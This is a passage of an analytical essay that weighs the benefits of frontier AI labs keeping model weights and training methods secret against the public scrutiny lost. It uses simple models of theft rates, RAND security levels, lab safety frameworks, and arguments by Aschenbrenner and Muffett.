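| 6 months | Closure never pays | One theft every 8 months |
| 12 months | Closure never pays | One theft every 24 months |

In the first column, if the harm from lost scrutiny rises from three months to five, thefts must become five times rarer for secrecy to remain worthwhile. At six months, even perfect security isn't enough, because rivals find the secret on their own too soon. A secret that would take rivals two years to find is worth keeping even if the lab guards it fairly badly.

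Open-weight models trail closed ones by two to seven months in most estimates. That lag already includes the effect of theft and copying, so it roughly measures the lead labs gain by closing their weights. Someone who would give up a year's lead to restore full scrutiny should therefore think closure isn't worth it today, while someone who would give up only a month should think it is. The estimates leave out the time a lab uses a model before releasing it, so they somewhat understate the value of closure.

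People will disagree about S, and some benefits of scrutiny, such as voters knowing what a company has built, are hard to express in months. The company is also a poor judge of S, because it earns the money that a lead brings while the public bears most of the harm from the missing scrutiny. A company that decides alone will therefore tend to set S too low.

### Why published methods change the sum

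A rival can use published weights at once, but it still has to train a model with a published method. If that takes three months, publishing the method leaves an average lead of 2.4 months. The average is less than three because the rival may succeed through its own work first.

With one theft every 12 months and the same three-month delay for the thief, the lead under closure is 4.8 months. The lab would still lead by 2.4 months if it published the method, so secrecy adds only 2.4 months, and that gain has to outweigh the lost scrutiny, S. If S is three months, closure breaks even at one theft every 28 months instead of every six. With perfect security, secrecy would add 3.6 months, so closure is never worth it if S is higher than that.

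Keeping methods secret thus gains less time than keeping weights secret, and according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, protecting methods also interferes more with research. The case for secrecy is still strong for a method that rivals would need two years to find, because perfect security would then add about 21 months.

### The price of security

Security can also set a lab back by months, since researchers work more slowly when they can't use the internet or talk freely to colleagues.

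| Lab | Average time between thefts | Expected lead | Price of security | Lead after the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 6 months | 3 months | 0 | 3 months |
| Strict | 30 months | 5 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| Sealed | No thefts | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |

The strict lab does best. A lab that moves from lax to strict security loses one month and gains two, while one that moves from strict to sealed loses three more and gains only one. If S were 3.5 months, closure would be worthwhile only for the strict lab, because the lax lab would lose too much to theft and the sealed lab too much to its own rules.

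The right amount of security depends mainly on how long the secret would otherwise last. If the rival needed 24 months to catch up alone, the same three labs would keep leads of about 4.8, 12.3 and 20 months, putting the sealed lab far ahead of the middle one.

Nobody has measured these downsides for an AI lab. In a separate study of how governments could regulate AI security, RAND warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, keep out small firms and harm American competitiveness. In its plan for handling dangerous models, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google repeatedly gives harm to innovation as a reason to recommend less security than it otherwise might.

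### How safe "state-proof" would be

RAND's levels describe which attackers a lab should "likely" stop, without giving a probability. A commenter on the forum LessWrong supplied one in the discussion of *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*. By "state-proof" security, roughly RAND's level 5, the commenter meant that a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. If the risk is the same every month, the theft rate is

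h = −ln(chance of no theft) / number of months

An 80% chance of keeping the weights safe for 24 months means a 0.9% risk of theft each month, and a 90% chance means a 0.4% risk. At those rates, the lab would lose its weights once every 9 to 19 years on average. If a rival would catch up alone in six months, the lab's lead would be 5.7 or 5.8 months, only slightly longer than the five months of the strict lab, which suffers a theft every 30 months. If the rival needed 24 months, state-proof security would extend the lead from 13 months to about 20 or 22.

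Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, defined the levels differently. A lab reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of keeping its weights from the matching class of attacker for two months. This allows a theft rate of 2.6% a month, three to six times the forum commenter's, even though the definition sounds stricter. At that rate, the lab would have a 54% chance of getting through two years without its weights being stolen. Two people who call a lab "level 5" can therefore mean very different risks. Neither monthly rate can safely be extrapolated far, since a patient intruder may spend the first months preparing and steal the weights later.

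Another commenter in the same discussion, who had worked in formal security, thought that nobody could protect a file in use for two years against a top-priority state operation. The commenter said labs would never accept the necessary isolation and would adopt a weaker substitute while calling it equivalent. The commenter preferred to prepare for the aftermath of a theft, but expected labs to resist this too, because they would have to admit that their defences would probably fail.

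Both this view and the opposing one are opinions, since no lab has tried level 5. In Dean's polls of security professionals, most thought companies would need the government's help to reach it. If the sceptic is right, no amount of spending can seal a lab. Closure could then still delay a determined state, but plans that rely on the state never getting the model would fail.

### Which level each purpose needs

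A developer needs much less security to keep out criminals than to keep out China. The table lists each purpose of closure with the RAND security level designed to stop the thieves who would defeat that purpose.

| Purpose | Thieves to stop | Level for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Keep dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists | Gangs and insiders who might use, sell or publish the model | 3 |
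| Stay ahead of competing companies | Industrial spies and disloyal staff | 3 |
| Keep the model out of routine state espionage | Intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 4 |
| Deny the model to a powerful state that badly wants it | The same agencies in their top-priority operations | 5 |

The leading labs are at or just below level 3, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives them the same rating. That is close to the security required for the first two purposes but far below what is required for the last.

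For models that could help people with modest resources make biological or chemical weapons, Google recommends "level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminals to RAND's level 2 but falls slightly short of level 3. Google reasons that the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a gang that has no use for the weapon advice could steal the model and sell it or post it online for anyone to use, which is a reason to prefer the full level 3.

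Level 3 protects against criminals only while they can't get the same ability elsewhere. Google accepts weaker security for a model if less protected models on the market can already do as much, since a thief would gain little. Once an open-weight developer catches up, typically after some months, keeping that model closed no longer serves this purpose.

Level 3 also gives a company most of the commercial protection that security can offer. Going further would do nothing about distillation and little to stop researchers from taking what they remember to a competitor. A company worried only about competitors therefore has no strong reason to exceed level 3.

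The companies themselves recommend security below level 5. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI research, and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost. It thinks level 3 is enough for the first kind because the speed-up comes from many models built into a lab's working methods, so stolen weights alone are less useful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly level 4 for automated research and for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons.

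A model that could automate AI research would be a top priority for intelligence agencies, so level 4 security is adequate only if the strongest states are not trying their hardest to steal it. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attacker not restrained by a credible safety regime.

A developer can also change which thieves it promises to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy so that its security standard at the time did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

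### Why one secure lab is not enough

A state that wants a frontier model can steal it from whichever lab guards it worst. Suppose three labs have equally good models, and a state could steal from two of them every 30 months on average and from the third every six months. The rates add up to 7/30 of a theft per month, so the state gets a model about every 4.3 months. If one of the two better-guarded labs made theft impossible, the state would still get one every five months. If the weakest lab instead matched the security of the other two, the state would get one every ten months.

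Google writes that its recommended security levels will be of limited use to society unless the whole field adopts them. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and does not commit to following the industry recommendations by itself. Its earlier policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

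The argument holds when the goal is to keep a model from a state. It also suits the companies, because each can use it to excuse its own security as long as another lab does less. It is weaker for the other goals. A lab that stops a gang from stealing its model prevents real harm if the gang can't easily steal from another lab, and a lab that protects its trade secrets benefits whatever its competitors do. A rule that binds every frontier lab would remove the excuse and make security less of a disadvantage, since no lab would fall behind its domestic competitors by complying.

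### The case for locking down the labs

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner described the same problem as a tragedy of the commons. A security programme that slows research by 10% could hurt a lab that adopts it alone, but if all American labs adopted it, the country would progress at 90% of full speed and keep the lead it gained. He thought that without such security the country would have no lead, because China would steal everything at once. He wrote that the difference between a lead of one to two years and one of one to two months would decide whether anyone had time to make superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safe.

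His conclusion follows if his numbers are right. If rivals would need 18 months to catch up on their own but could steal each advance within a month on average, the lead would be slightly less than one month. Without theft, the lead would be 18 months, and a 10% slowdown over that time would shorten it by only 1.8 months.

The case is much closer if the rival would catch up on its own in six months and steals a secret every 12 months. Ending theft would add two months to the lab's lead, but the slowdown sets the lab back 1.2 months a year. The slowdown would use up the gain in 20 months, unless it also held back rivals who learn from the lab's work. The dispute is therefore mostly about how far ahead the labs would be if nothing leaked.

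Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead by default and the gap between closed and open models to widen greatly as labs stopped publishing. More than two years later, the lag is still measured in months. He could answer that leaks have kept it short, and the measurements cannot rule this out. But stronger security would not have prevented the spread of the kind of advance he most wanted to protect, a successor to simply training larger models on more text. It spread after OpenAI announced o1, and rivals then did much of the work themselves.

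Aschenbrenner also argued that methods are easier to defend than they look, since perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough. Dean's assumptions allow a rough test. He supposed that 0.5% of staff with access to the best secrets are spies or act under coercion, roughly the rate among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. At that rate, at least one such person is almost certain to be among 1,000 people with access, but the chance falls to 63% with 200 people and 14% with 30. Aschenbrenner is right that cutting access helps a great deal, but only if the wider group who know the general idea can't give the method away.

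Aschenbrenner's example of success is the trading firm, which keeps its advantage even though an employee could explain its best ideas to a competitor in an hour. But trading firms don't have to sell access to what their methods produce, as most AI developers do. His historical example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and, with no published result to correct them, chose heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake. This was a success for closure more than for security. It also depended on a rival's error, whereas an AI lab that doubts a method can test it on its own chips.

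Aschenbrenner accepted that companies could not stop a determined state alone. A security expert told him that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%. Such a project would strengthen the labs' defences but could also hide more of their work from the public, which would raise S.

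Export controls could also lengthen a lead. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends stronger controls on chipmaking equipment, partly to give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated AI research. If such controls doubled the time a rival needs to catch up without theft from six months to 12, the expected lead with a theft every 12 months would rise from four months to six, the same increase as ending theft would bring.

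### The case that guarding weights is pointless

Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, compared model weights to the source code of Unix, AT&T's operating system. AT&T gave universities the code for research under severe legal restrictions, but people largely ignored these and secretly copied and hoarded the code for about 20 years. Then Linux, an open-source system, became a credible replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix died out. Muffett concluded that the way to compete is to give technology away and innovate faster than everyone else.

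He saw the same thing starting in AI. Less than two years after the first leak of a big company's model, hobbyists were running a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 computers. He thought RAND's advice suited a company's personnel database but was useless for frontier weights.

Muffett's argument is strongest where rivals can soon build an equivalent. Linux replaced Unix because other programmers wrote a new system, and no protection of AT&T's code could have stopped them. Such cases have a high r in the break-even formula. If rivals would match a model on their own in three months, closure could not make up for a loss of three months or more, however good the security was.

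But by Muffett's own dates, AT&T's badly kept secret lasted about two decades. Even a few months of secrecy are worth a great deal to an AI company, and closed labs have so far earned far more from their models than open-weight developers appear to have. His advice to run faster is also easier to follow for a company with plenty of chips, which could give more away and still lead, than for one with a tenth as many, which can't count on speed.

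The Unix comparison also leaves out misuse, since a stolen operating system did not help anyone build a weapon. Muffett's other two examples, the spread of strong encryption and the copying of music and films, show that governments and companies struggle to contain files that many people want. But those files had already reached the public, unlike weights that are stored on only a few servers and have not yet leaked. Muffett is therefore a better guide to what companies should expect commercially than to whether a lab should publish a model that is good at designing pathogens.

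### Partial closure

A developer can also reduce S without releasing its weights. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months with some passages removed, and discloses where. It plans to give outside reviewers a nearly complete version. They would have 30 days to publish their own assessment, including whether the removals were reasonable, but could not reveal confidential details such as a model's size, cost or architecture.

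In the six-month example, if a review cut the months lost to reduced scrutiny from five to three, closure would break even with a theft every six months instead of every 30 months. The reviewers add some risk of leaks. If their copies led to one extra theft every five years, a lab that already suffered one a year would have a lead of 3.75 months instead of 4. Giving up that week of lead would be worthwhile to recover two months' worth of scrutiny.

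The policy requires such a review if redactions would stop a reader from judging the risk and the model either can automate AI research or has helped double the pace of progress. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review at other times, though that review may stay private. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and chooses the reviewers, who need the Trust's approval and must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns should not block evaluations that are critical to safety, and that everyone use the same terms for different depths of access. Common terms would make it easier to see when a company had offered less access than its competitors.

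### Delayed publication and open release

A developer could also keep a method secret for a limited time and then publish it. Suppose a rival would take an average of six months to catch up alone and steals secrets every 12 months on average. After six months, the rival has a 22% chance of still lacking the method, so publishing then shortens the developer's lead by less than a month on average. After a year, the chance is 5% and the average loss is about six days.

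Delay also reduces the benefit to scrutiny, because outsiders would learn how a model worked only after its developer had replaced it several times. They would still learn a lot, since labs carry methods over from one model to the next. A fixed date would help outsiders more than a general intention to publish, because they could plan around it and would notice if the company missed it. The date should depend on the secret. Most training tricks could probably be published after a year, but a method whose main use is to make a model better at attacking power grids should have no publication date.

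The same reasoning applies to weights. Once open-weight models have matched a closed model, keeping its weights secret protects little, and the developer could publish them without losing much of its lead. Academics could then study the inside of a model that millions of people had used. The developer would first have to check whether the weights reveal anything it still wants to protect, such as a training method or a weakness that its newer models share.

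Release on the first day is harder to justify for a frontier model because it gives up the entire lead. It makes sense for someone who thinks the lead is very short or secret development is very dangerous, and for a developer whose model is not at the frontier. Google's framework would allow it, because the company can skip the recommended security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

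### What a month is worth when AI does the research

All these calculations are based on AI progressing at an ordinary pace. The first commenter in the LessWrong discussion wanted level 5 security by the time AI speeds up AI research tenfold. Soon after that point, they wanted equally strong protection for methods and against outsiders secretly running the model on the lab's own computers.

Suppose a lab with such an AI is four months ahead of a rival without one, and in those months makes as much progress as the rival would in 40. If the rival has to cover that distance at its old speed, it needs about 40 months to catch up instead of a few. The expected lead is then 9 months with one theft every 12 months, and 40 months without theft. Ending theft would add about 31 months, compared with two in the original example. The forum commenter's state-proof standard would secure 29 to 34 months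 of lead. This is the situation in which level 5 could be worthwhile and the sealed lab beats the strict one.

Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of an automated researcher's weights. A rival that had them could start speeding up its own work at once, even if it had been far behind.

The real effect would probably be smaller. The forum commenter and Anthropic both point out that ten times as much research labour does not produce ten times as much progress if experiments have to wait for chips. A thief also needs enough chips to run thousands of copies of the model, and China has far fewer than the United States. Most importantly, a rival that is four months behind may build its own automated researcher four months later, so its catch-up time might not rise nearly as much.

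Faster research makes theft from a closed lab more damaging, but it also makes lost scrutiny more harmful, because outsiders have less time to find a problem before the next system arrives. It therefore does not settle whether a lab should be more closed.

A longer lead helps safety only if the leader uses it. Anthropic has made a limited promise to do so. If it builds a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. But closed labs can't easily tell how far their competitors have got, so Anthropic may struggle to find the evidence that would trigger the promise. An outside body that could confirm the leader's position without revealing anyone's methods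 would make such promises more useful.

The timing of security matters as much as the level. Dean estimated that even a top-priority government effort, helped by very capable AI, would need about a year to take a lab from level 3 to level 5. If a determined state could steal a level 3 lab's weights every six months on average, the lab would have about a 14% chance of getting through that year without a theft. A lab that waits until it has an automated researcher to start building level 5 defences would therefore probably finish them after its weights had been stolen.
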